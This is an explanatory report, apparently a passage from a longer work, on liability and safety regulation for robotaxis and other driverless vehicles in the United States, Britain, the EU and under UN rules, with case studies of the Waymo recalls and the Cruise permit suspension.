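In 2025, the cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo, alleging that a passenger had opened a robotaxi's door into her path and that the car's warning system had failed to prevent it. A taxi driver might have told the passenger to wait. If Waymo has replaced the driver with a warning system, a court has to decide how much of the driver's duty the company has taken on. Blaming only the passenger could make them another moral crumple zone.

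### Proposals for new rules

In 2023, the legal scholar William Widen and Philip Koopman proposed writing Koopman's standard for negligent driving into law. A "computer driver" would have the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay for any breach. In 2019, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility", under which manufacturers of highly automated cars would pay for all injuries arising from the cars' operation. Governments could also rely on compulsory insurance, as Britain does, or on a public fund that pays victims regardless of fault.

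| Proposal | Effect on victims | Effect on safety incentives | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care for a computer driver | They prove bad driving, not bad software | Companies pay for careless driving | A familiar standard makes costs easier to predict |
| Manufacturer enterprise responsibility | They collect without proving fault or a defect | Manufacturers gain from preventing every kind of crash | Costs per mile rise, but lawsuits become rarer |
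| Compulsory insurance | They can count on a solvent payer | Strong only if premiums follow the safety record | Small companies can survive a large claim |
| No-fault fund | They receive quick but usually limited payments | Weak if every company pays the same levy | Costs are highly predictable |

If the computer driver owed a duty of care, the cyclist's lawyer could show a video of the turn and argue that a careful person would have checked the bicycle lane. But a human standard may suit computers badly. A robotaxi might avoid liability for hitting someone in the dark because no person could have seen them, even though its sensors should have. That is a good reason to keep product liability and make the duty of care an additional claim, which would still spare most victims the cost of examining the software.

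Widen and Koopman would hold the manufacturer liable, whereas Burton and colleagues would hold the business that operates the system liable. The difference disappears when one company both makes and operates the system. When two companies are involved, the manufacturer can fix the software, but the operator decides where to send the vehicle and whether to maintain it. Victims would be best protected if they could claim from either company and leave the two to divide the cost by contract.

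Abraham and Rabin's plan, intended for a time when automated cars are common, would replace most lawsuits against manufacturers with payments from a fund the manufacturers finance. The obvious objection is that a manufacturer would pay even when a drunk driver hits its car. Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. Assuming $50,000 per crash, paying for all of them would cost 3.4 cents a mile. IIHS thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in ten of 64 crashes. Paying for only that share would cost about half a cent a mile.

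The extra three cents is small compared with a typical taxi fare, and it would save much of the expense of arguing over fault. It would also give manufacturers a reason to make their cars better at avoiding other people's mistakes. But a developer with a worse safety record or little money could find the cost prohibitive, and some careless drivers would avoid paying for part of the harm they cause.

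Insurance can reward safety in a similar way. Suppose a fleet drives 312 million miles a year, about what Waymo's now does, and each injury claim costs $50,000. If the fleet cuts its claims from two to one per million miles, it saves its insurer $15.6 million a year. The operator has a reason to make that improvement if its premium falls as well. Swiss Re's study of Waymo's claims shows that insurers can assess a large fleet's record. A new developer, however, has little record to assess.

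A shared software fault is harder to insure because it could cause thousands of claims on the same day. Insurers might limit their coverage or charge more than small companies can afford. Insurers could share the risk with reinsurers, and a government could cover losses above a very high limit. The government should charge for that protection, because otherwise taxpayers would subsidize companies that take large risks.

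New Zealand has had a broad no-fault scheme since 1974. It pays for treatment and part of the lost earnings after an accident, and victims generally can't sue for compensation. A similar fund would help the cyclist quickly even if nobody understood the perception error. Its main weakness is that a flat levy would make careful companies subsidize careless ones. The fund could instead charge each company according to its crash record and recover money from those that had been grossly negligent, but it would then need investigators and have to bring some of the lawsuits it was meant to avoid.

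Businesses often warn that more liability will discourage useful technology, and the Chamber of Commerce calls large verdicts like the one against Tesla an "innovation tax". Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor made a stronger version of this argument in 2012. If driverless cars prevent 80 of every 100 crashes, society benefits, but the manufacturer may have to pay for the remaining 20, which drivers and their insurers would have paid for before. The manufacturer could therefore abandon a product that saves lives.

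The manufacturer can recover some of that cost through its prices, because customers no longer need to pay a driver or insure themselves for driving. Waymo has built its large fleet under ordinary American tort law, so liability has not stopped a well-funded company with a good safety record. Its success is weaker evidence that smaller developers can do the same, because a single award the size of the one in Benavides could bankrupt them.

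## How does the United States regulate driverless vehicles?

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a design before sale. NHTSA, the federal regulator, mostly acts after sale, when a defect appears. The federal standards cover brakes, lights and airbags but not how well software drives, so each state decides whether driverless cars may use its roads. Congress has considered several bills to create a national system, but none had become law by early December 2026.

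### The vehicle and the driver

Under a 1966 law, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, each of which sets a requirement and a way to test it. The brake standard, for example, requires a car to stop from 100 kilometers per hour within 70 meters. Under this system, called self-certification, the manufacturer does whatever testing it thinks it needs and puts a label on the car certifying that it complies. NHTSA buys and tests some models each year, and it can fine a company whose certification turns out to be false.

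The agency can also act on defects, since a car can meet every standard and still have a fault that creates an unreasonable risk. Once a manufacturer decides its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA and must then fix them for free. If the company disagrees that there is a defect, NHTSA can investigate, order a recall and defend the order in court. For driverless cars, this power matters more than the standards, because no federal standard covers how a car should behave beside a school bus or a row of cones.

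The federal government regulates vehicle safety, while states license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws. This division was simple when the car and the driver were separate. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle, which makes it a federal matter, but it also makes the decisions that a state examiner would test in a person. Neither the federal government nor the states are clearly responsible for testing how well it drives.

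Federal law already preempts, or displaces, some state law. Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not set a different one. No federal standard covers automated driving, so for now the states have a lot of freedom to regulate it.

### California and Texas

California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers. The department can suspend a permit immediately if it decides that the cars are an unreasonable risk to the public.

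Texas used to require little more than insurance, registration, a data recorder and a vehicle able to obey traffic law. A 2025 law that took full effect in late May 2026 requires companies to get state authorization before carrying passengers or freight without a driver. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) introduced the law to viewers who had recently seen one Waymo try to enter a carpool lane the wrong way and another drive into floodwater.

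To get authorization in Texas, a company states that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure, and that they meet federal standards or have an exemption. It also gives the state a plan for how police and fire crews should deal with the vehicles. Texas relies on these statements and does not test the driving, so its system is close to self-certification at the state level. The state can suspend or revoke the authorization.

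| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Separate permits for each stage of testing, for deployment and for carrying passengers | One authorization for commercial driverless service |
| Basis | Applications, testing history and reports to two agencies | Mainly the company's own statements |
| Traffic violation | Police send the company a notice of noncompliance | Police can ticket the owner of the automated driving system |
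| Later action | The state can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization |

California and Texas also treat traffic violations differently. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They couldn't write a ticket because state law provided for ticketing a human driver, and the car had none. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The notice carries no fine, but the company has to pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. In Texas, the owner of an automated driving system has counted as the vehicle's operator under traffic law since 2017, so the company gets the ticket.

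A ticket for a few hundred dollars is trivial for a company with thousands of cars. California's notices could have more effect because they go to the agency that controls the company's permits, but only if the agency acts on repeated notices.

Texas bars cities and other local bodies from regulating automated driving. In fall 2025, the Austin school district counted 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, but it could only ask the company to stay off the roads during student pickup and drop-off. An NHTSA official then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

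### The June 2026 recall

The recall of 3,871 Waymo robotaxis in June 2026 shows how the federal defect system works when a company cooperates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed and later updated, gives most of the dates for this recall, and the agency's reply gives the date of the first filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
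| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts its review and then limits freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again until engineers find and address the causes |
| June 1 | Waymo's Safety Board asks for more information |
| June 8 | The board decides on a recall |
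| June 12 | Waymo reports the defect to NHTSA |
| June 16 | Waymo starts to install new software |
| June 25 | Waymo starts to return to freeways |
| June 29 | Every car capable of driverless operation has the new software |

Waymo conducted the investigation and found that the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update was meant to correct both faults and to slow the car whenever it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote workers help more if a car entered one.

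Waymo described the recall as voluntary and said it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators" (Quartz, 2026). The recall was voluntary in that NHTSA had not ordered it. But once the board decided that there was a safety defect, the law required Waymo to report it within five working days, and Waymo filed on the fourth working day.

This deadline is weak because it depends on when the company decides that a defect exists. Fifty-eight days passed between the first incident and the board's decision. NHTSA can penalize a company that delays after it should have recognized a defect, but it first has to find out what the company knew. In this case the delay probably did little harm, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime, which protected road workers more than earlier paperwork would have.

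Recall law is designed for manufacturers that sell their cars to people, who must then bring them to a dealer for repair, and many owners never do. Waymo owned every affected car, so it had no owners to notify and finished the update in 13 days. It estimated that 100 percent of the cars had the defect, since they all shared the faulty software.

### Checking whether the repair worked

NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency's letter acknowledging the recall, requires Waymo to submit eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, and every recalled Waymo had received it before the first report was due. The reports are a good check on a company that has to replace a million airbags, but they don't show whether new software keeps a car out of closed lanes.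 The new software's failure to do so became clear only in November, when Waymos entered closed lanes near Burlingame. California acted before Waymo filed a second recall.

NHTSA has a better tool, the recall query, which it uses to investigate whether a remedy was adequate. It is now using one for Waymo's behavior around school buses. The agency opened the original investigation in October 2025 because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and Waymo filed a recall that December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would slow or stop for a bus, then drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

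Waymo said it had installed the fix in every affected car by mid-November 2025, before it filed the recall. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after the fix. The fleet was also driving many more miles by then, so the count doesn't prove that each car was performing worse. But Waymo had presented the problem as solved, and its cars might still fail to stop for children crossing the road.

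This kind of failure also occurs with driver-assistance systems. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA had questioned whether Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall did enough to keep drivers attentive. The agency had found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, in which 14 people died. A software recall is quick and cheap, so a company can easily release a weak fix, and the regulator may need to see many more incidents before it can tell that the fix is weak.

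### How Cruise lost its permits

The Cruise case shows what happens when a company isn't candid. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to a safer place, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

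The next day, Cruise employees met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles and played a video of the crash. The department said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Lawyers whom Cruise later hired to investigate reported that the staff had tried to show the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and that nobody told the officials about the dragging. The department learned of it ten days later from another government agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

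On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

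California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, while the federal penalty took almost a year. NHTSA had never given Cruise a permit that it could suspend, so it would have had to establish a defect or an imminent danger before it could force the cars off the road. The difference in timing doesn't necessarily mean that NHTSA is a slower or weaker agency.

The permit system had its own weakness, because the state relied on Cruise's account of the crash. If no other agency had seen the full video, Cruise might have kept carrying passengers in cars with the same fault. A state could reduce that risk by requiring operators to hand over complete recordings after any serious crash.

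### Cars without pedals

Some federal standards assume that every car has a human driver. In June 2026, the government proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles that no person will ever drive, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported. These vehicles would still have to meet the performance requirements for braking.

In an interview republished by Claims Journal as *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said he wanted to keep "those same performance requirements but get rid of the design-restricting elements". The agency is also looking at rules on mirrors and standards that refer indirectly to a steering wheel.

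Driving software that uses cameras doesn't need mirrors. Removing the pedals and steering wheel is harder to justify, because firefighters and police officers have used them to move stuck Waymos. If a car has no manual controls, its operator needs another reliable way to clear it from the road, even when the phone network is down.

Until the standards change, a manufacturer whose car can't meet one of them must apply to NHTSA for an exemption. A commercial exemption lasts for up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox, whose robotaxi has seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals, received one in July 2026, which allowed it to start charging for rides. Zoox had instead self-certified the vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether that certification was valid.

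Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. Techdirt's *Nhtsa stories* reports that in September 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether the Cybercabs Tesla had put into service in Austin broke federal standards. Techdirt, a technology site and harsh critic of Tesla, accuses the company of refusing to take part in the exemption process. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called the investigation "an indication that NHTSA is super frustrated with Tesla". The dispute tests self-certification, under which the manufacturer decides that its car complies and the regulator may disagree only after the car is on the street.

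The limit of 2,500 vehicles a year is a serious obstacle for companies that want fleets of cars without ordinary controls. A company would need eight years to put 20,000 on the road, the number Waymo wants by the end of 2027. The limit does not affect Waymo for now because its cars still have ordinary controls.

Morrison also plans the first federal rules on how an automated driving system drives. NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies", such as responding properly to a school bus, and write a test for each. It will start by asking the public and the industry for comments, and it hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In the meantime, the agency has told companies to keep their cars from interfering with emergency crews, though Morrison said the next step would be discussions with developers.

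### The bills in Congress

Two bills would put the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, at the center of federal regulation.

| | SELF DRIVE Act | BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Vehicles with Level 3, 4 or 5 systems | Commercial vehicles at those levels, mainly heavy trucks and buses |
| Safety case | Required, with no approval before sale | Required, and must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver |
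| Data | A national repository of crashes and miles driven | Existing crash reporting becomes permanent |
| State laws | States could not ban the sale of systems that have a safety case | Federal officials could set aside some state rules, one at a time |
| Progress | Subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026 | Committee approved it 62 to 2 in May 2026 |

The January draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a manufacturer to describe the driving system's hardware, software and operational design domain, and the methods and acceptance criteria it used to evaluate the system's driving. The manufacturer would also have to explain how the system detects the limits of its domain, obeys local traffic law and responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. A driverless car would have to give passengers a way to make it stop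 safely and let them out.

That draft makes some of the most useful parts of a safety case optional. A safety case "may" describe how the company checks software updates before release, monitors its cars in service and learns from near misses. It is odd to make the description of update checks optional, because the failures at school buses and freeway closures both involved software that a company had already updated to fix the problem.

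Companies would have to report to the data repository every quarter, for at least five years, how many miles their automated systems had driven, so that outsiders could calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox as well as Waymo. States would have access to the data but could not require companies to submit the same crash reports separately.

The BUILD America 250 Act is a five-year highway funding bill with a section on autonomous trucks and buses. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in *The BUILD America 250 Act* that the section wouldn't apply to most robotaxis because they are too light. It would make the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck take on the duties of a human driver while the system is driving. Victims of a crash with a driverless truck would then no longer have to argue over whether a company can owe a driver's duty of care.

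The bill also has stricter staffing rules. Remote drivers and assistants would have to be in the United States and hold commercial licenses. School buses and trucks with hazardous cargo would need a human operator on board. Sidley points out a tension in this requirement, since a system would have to be proven at least as safe as a human driver but would still need a human on board where a crash could do the most harm. One answer is that an operator on a school bus could also lead children out after a fire.

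The bill won a large majority in committee but then stalled in the full House. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, expected the full House to vote in June or July, although their headline implied that it already had. In July, Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported that the vote would not happen until after the August recess. By November 6, the House had not debated or voted on the bill and had fewer than 20 working days left, according to Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.

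The SELF DRIVE Act is further behind. In June, Peters and colleagues noted that the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on the act, and that the committee's leaders hoped to attach it to the final highway package. That package has stalled too. Earlier versions of the act, introduced in 2017 and 2021, failed.

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, when Democrats will take over the House. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transportation committee, wants to use the highway bill as a starting point, so its truck rules have a fair chance of returning. Davis, who writes for a group that campaigns for safer streets and public transit, would prefer to start again.

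Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat whose district includes Burlingame, has introduced a much narrower bill on how driverless vehicles respond to emergencies. It isn't law either. Because the bill is narrow, Congress could settle the problem of blocked fire engines without first agreeing on how to judge a whole driving system.

### "Stated in objective terms"

The 1966 law requires federal vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms", and courts have enforced this. In 1972, a federal appeals court sent back part of NHTSA's early rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Two laboratories could have tested the same car with slightly different dummies and reached different results. The court wanted manufacturers to be able to use instrument readings, rather than someone's opinion, to determine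 whether their cars complied.

A safety case depends on the kind of judgment that this rule excludes. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* lists words in the SELF DRIVE Act that reasonable people could interpret differently, including "sufficient", "appropriately" and "relevant". Suppose a company argues that its car responds appropriately to cyclists because it passes them with a gap of three feet, but an NHTSA engineer thinks the gap should be five feet at 40 mph. Measuring the gap would not settle which of them is right about "appropriately".

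The draft would let NHTSA write "objective content requirements", which are meant to avoid the problem. An official could then check that a safety case has a chapter on cyclists, a hazard analysis and a list of test results. That would prevent a company from releasing a car with no safety case, but a long, badly reasoned one would pass. If NHTSA rejected it for its reasoning, the company could argue in court that the agency was enforcing an opinion.

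Morrison's planned tests of driving behavior avoid that difficulty. They are meant to let a manufacturer "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". A test might place a school bus with flashing lights on a closed road and require the car to stay stopped in all 100 runs. Such a test is objective, but it can't cover much. By the zero-event formula, 100 clean runs show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. A fleet that encountered 1,000 stopped school buses a day could pass the test and still drive past as many as 30 of them. Developers would also know the test in advance and could tune their software to it.

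Tests and safety cases work better together. Tests can set a minimum for situations that every car will encounter, and a safety case can explain why the car should also handle situations nobody tested. Congress would probably have to explicitly authorize NHTSA to judge the quality of that explanation, and give it the engineers to do so. A new law can make this exception to existing law, but the January draft doesn't clearly do so.

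### The arguments over self-certification and preemption

Supporters of self-certification value certainty and speed. If an agency had to approve each software version, a company that updates its software every few weeks would face repeated delays, including when it needed to fix known faults. Waymo's low injury rate is good evidence that a careful company can build safe cars without federal approval.

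Critics reply that the system depends too much on companies being careful. Techdirt calls the existing standards "already fairly lax", and they do not cover driving. The school-bus case supports the critics more strongly than any general complaint, because families in Austin found out how the software behaved before NHTSA did. A limited reform would keep self-certification for ordinary updates but require a company to prove to NHTSA that a safety repair works before its cars return to the conditions in which they failed.

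Supporters of federal preemption object to what they call a "patchwork" of state rules. The complaint is strongest for trucks, because a load from Texas to California crosses two other states. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as more states try to regulate the trucks. Some places still require a person on board, as Washington, D.C. does for tests there.

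Others blame trial lawyers. In an opinion column, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) says the biggest obstacle is "the industry that profits when people get injured or killed in car accidents". Lawyers do have a financial interest, and a dispute over injured passengers' right to sue helped stall a Senate bill in 2018. But victims also rely on that right to get compensation, so opposing a bill that limits it isn't proof of bad faith. The restrictions that have hurt robotaxi companies most, on Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026, came from regulators responding to what the cars had done.

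The best argument against broad preemption is that California acted quickly both times. A federal law that took away the state's power to suspend a fleet would remove the fastest safeguard in the American system, unless it gave NHTSA a similar power.

Sidley expects the SELF DRIVE Act to "slice that patchwork" of state rules "to tatters", but also notes that the text forbids states only from banning the manufacture, sale or introduction of automated vehicles that have a safety case. States could perhaps still regulate cars already in use and revoke an operator's license. On that reading, California could still have barred Waymo from its freeways in November, but a state that refused to allow driverless cars at all would have a much weaker legal position. Under the milder bill for trucks, federal officials could set aside a stricter state rule only after finding that it had no safety benefit,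 conflicted with federal rules or placed an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. They already have this power over ordinary trucking rules and have rarely used it.

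## How do countries that require approval before release regulate them?

In Britain, the European Union and China, a company needs an authority's approval before it can sell a driverless car or carry the public in one. Britain has the most complete law of the three, but most of it will not take effect until the second half of 2027, and London's first autonomous taxis still have drivers. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation under which authorities both audit how a developer manages safety and test its cars. It is too early to tell whether prior approval makes driverless cars safer, because the places that rely on it have few such cars or publish little about their performance.

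### Type approval

In type approval, an authority tests or audits a design before the manufacturer may sell it. To sell a new car in Germany, for example, a manufacturer gives the approval authority a file of documents and a sample car, and a laboratory checks the brakes, lights and crash protection against the rules for each. If the car passes, the authority approves the type. The manufacturer then certifies that every car it builds matches the approved one, and the authority checks the factory from time to time.

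Approving a design by testing a sample works well for brakes, because every car built to that design has the same brakes. But driving software may change several times a year, so the manufacturer has to tell the authority about updates that affect an approved function and may need an extension of the approval. Design approval also doesn't cover running a taxi service, which usually needs separate permission.

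### One taxi under the British Act

Once the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is fully in force, a company that wants to run driverless taxis in London will first need the transport secretary to authorize the car. The car's own equipment must control it, and nobody may be monitoring it in order to step in immediately. A taxi could meet this test if it sometimes requests advice from a remote worker, but not if the worker has to watch it constantly.

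The taxi must also drive to "an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary judges this for particular places and conditions, which the authorization must list. This makes the taxi's operational design domain a legal limit as well as an engineering one. A taxi could therefore pass for central London but fail for narrow country lanes.

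Parliament left the meaning of "acceptably" to a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the cars. Both houses of Parliament have to approve the statement, and the transport secretary can't authorize any car until they do.

The Act then divides the duties of a human driver among several parties:

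| Party | Responsible for |
|---|---|
| Authorized self-driving entity, usually the developer or manufacturer | How the car drives, and whether it continues to pass the test |
| Licensed operator | Detecting and dealing with problems during a trip |
| Permit holder | The passenger service, including safeguarding and access for disabled people |
| Passenger | Nothing about how the car drives |

One company can fill the first three roles. The self-driving entity and the operator must be competent, financially sound and of good repute. A public register will name the self-driving entity for each authorized car, so an injured cyclist or a police officer can look up which of several suppliers is responsible for the car's driving.

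The Act has different rules for a private car that drives itself only on motorways and then hands control back. The person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They must stay awake, be fit to drive and keep off their phone, and they remain responsible for insurance and for children's seat belts. When the car asks them to take over, it must give them enough time, drive safely in the meantime and cope safely if they don't respond. The immunity makes it harder for prosecutors to turn the user into a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

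### Duties and penalties after approval

Britain's transport secretary can suspend an authorization, or change its terms, after a single traffic offense. The secretary can also suspend it temporarily on suspicion alone while officials investigate, and the order can take effect as soon as the company receives it. If a fleet drove into closed motorway lanes, for example, the secretary could remove motorways from its authorization but let the cars keep running in town.

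Officials can also order a company to prevent similar offenses, and can fine it if it doesn't. Ministers may tie the maximum fine to the company's turnover, which would make it harder to treat fines as a routine cost. Officials can also issue a redress notice, which requires a company to compensate road users for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance". Drivers stuck behind a row of stalled robotaxis could be compensated even if nobody crashed, provided the company had broken a rule or its cars had broken traffic law.

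The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold it. This matters because regulators depend on companies' own accounts of what went wrong, as California did after the Cruise crash in 2023. Officials can get a warrant to search a company's premises, and ministers can require police forces and local councils to report incidents. The government must publish an annual report on how authorized cars perform.

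Separate inspectors will investigate serious incidents to find their causes. Like the NTSB in the United States, they will make safety recommendations but won't assign blame or impose penalties. Companies may be more candid with inspectors who can't fine them, but will be free to reject the recommendations.

### What is in force in Britain

Most of this system is not yet operating. The dates below for permits, safety principles and advertising rules come from *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, a July 2026 summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

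| Part of the system | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Passenger permits | In force since May 15, 2026, but without the section on civil penalties |
| Statement of safety principles | Draft; the consultation closed on September 9 |
| Ban on advertising unapproved cars as "self-driving" | Starts on January 7, 2027 |
| Car authorization and operator licenses | Due in the second half of 2027 |

Until then, companies can apply to a pilot scheme that relies partly on older laws. A driverless taxi needs an exemption from vehicle rules, such as the one against leaving a car unattended, and a place on an official list of cars that can drive themselves safely. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials review the company's safety case and visit its operations center. They allow remote workers only to give advice, which would rule out the remote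 driving that Tesla uses as a last resort. The company must report serious occurrences within 24 hours and submit fuller reports within 30 days. A taxi with no driver's seat or manual controls is unlikely to qualify, because the approval rules are still written for vehicles with a driver.

The taxi also needs a passenger permit. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules, permits can last up to five years, but the first pilot permits last only about 12 to 18 months. The national Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency decides whether to grant a permit after consulting the emergency services. For a taxi-like service in London, the agency also needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. TfL has six weeks to answer under Part 5 of the Act. If it misses the deadline, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as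 having agreed.

Companies applied for pilots from May 22. In early September, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had finished even the first stage of the permit process in London. Uber and the British developer Wayve instead launched paid rides there on September 3 under ordinary private-hire licenses, which require a driver, who remains legally responsible for the whole trip. The service began with 12 cars in a city of more than nine million people.

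The government had promised driverless taxis in London by spring 2026. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delay by not publishing its guidelines for consent. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, found that disputes inside TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall all contributed. The six-week rule gives some reason to doubt that TfL alone was to blame, since TfL could not block a formal request just by staying silent. But a company has good reason to wait for the guidelines, because a refusal with reasons ends the application and the law provides no specific right of appeal, according to the government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026).

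Local politicians want more control. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the government to give TfL the power to grant permits. The committee was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's more complex streets. That doubt is reasonable, but only driving in London can settle it. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee also wants TfL to limit fleet sizes, and that Mayor Sadiq Khan has raised the possibility of a cap.

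### From testing a function to auditing a company

Much of European vehicle approval is based on United Nations regulations written by WP.29, a forum of governments. In 2020, WP.29 adopted its first regulation for a car that drives itself, UN Regulation 157. It covers a Level 3 system that keeps a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation originally limited the system to 60 kilometers per hour, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130.

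Because the task is so narrow, the rules can be exact. Suppose another car cuts in front while moving more slowly, with a speed difference of v meters per second. The automated car must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The 6 is the braking rate in meters per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a short delay before the brakes take hold. If the automated car is traveling at 60 kilometers per hour and the other at 40, v is about 5.6 meters per second and the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 meters. A laboratory can stage that maneuver on a track and measure the result.

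Nobody could write such a formula for everything a city taxi meets, including a police officer's hand signals and a stroller half hidden by a van. Regulation 157 already combined track tests with a review of the manufacturer's safety documents. On June 24, 2026, WP.29 adopted a regulation, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that relies much more on such reviews. It covers cars, vans, trucks and buses, and doesn't limit them to one maneuver or kind of road.

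Under the new regulation, a manufacturer has to satisfy the approval authority in four ways:

- An audit of its safety management system, meaning the procedures and staff it uses to find dangers, approve software and correct faults throughout the life of the car.
- A safety case arguing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.
- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, with evidence that the simulations are realistic enough for their purpose.
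- Monitoring and reports once the cars are in use, so that the authority can check whether the safety case still holds.

In the case of Waymo's closed-lane failures, a track test might have shown that a car obeyed one arrangement of cones. An auditor could also ask how the company had chosen the arrangements it tested, who had approved the repair and what would make it suspend freeway driving again. Like TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, however, the audit would be better evidence of good procedures than of a safe car, so the authority also needs engineers who can challenge the safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

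### Who is bound by the UN rules

Regulation 185 was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, expected it to take effect "in around a month" after adoption, but that seems too soon because the 1958 treaty behind the regulation gives governments six months from the UN's formal notice to object. Regulation 157 followed that timetable. It was adopted in June 2020 and entered into force the following January, so January 2027 is a more likely date for Regulation 185.

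The regulation will then bind the treaty's members, except those that have objected or given notice that they won't apply it yet (United Nations, 2026). Members include the EU, Britain and Japan. They generally have to accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the process in each country. But each country still decides whether its traffic law allows driverless cars and who may run a taxi service.

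The United States and China don't belong to the 1958 treaty. WP.29 adopted a parallel set of rules under a 1998 treaty that includes both. A country that votes for rules under that treaty has to consider putting them into national law but doesn't have to adopt them. An American manufacturer could therefore need a full audit to sell a driverless car in France while still self-certifying the same car at home.

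### Approval in the European Union

The EU adopted its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, before the UN did. Like the UN's, they require a safety management audit, a review of the safety case, tests, and reports once vehicles are in service. But manufacturers could use them only for small production runs of up to 1,500 cars of each type per year. At that rate, a company with one type of car would need more than 13 years to build the 20,000 robotaxis Waymo wants. Since 2025, the European Commission has planned to lift the limit in stages, starting with cars that park themselves.

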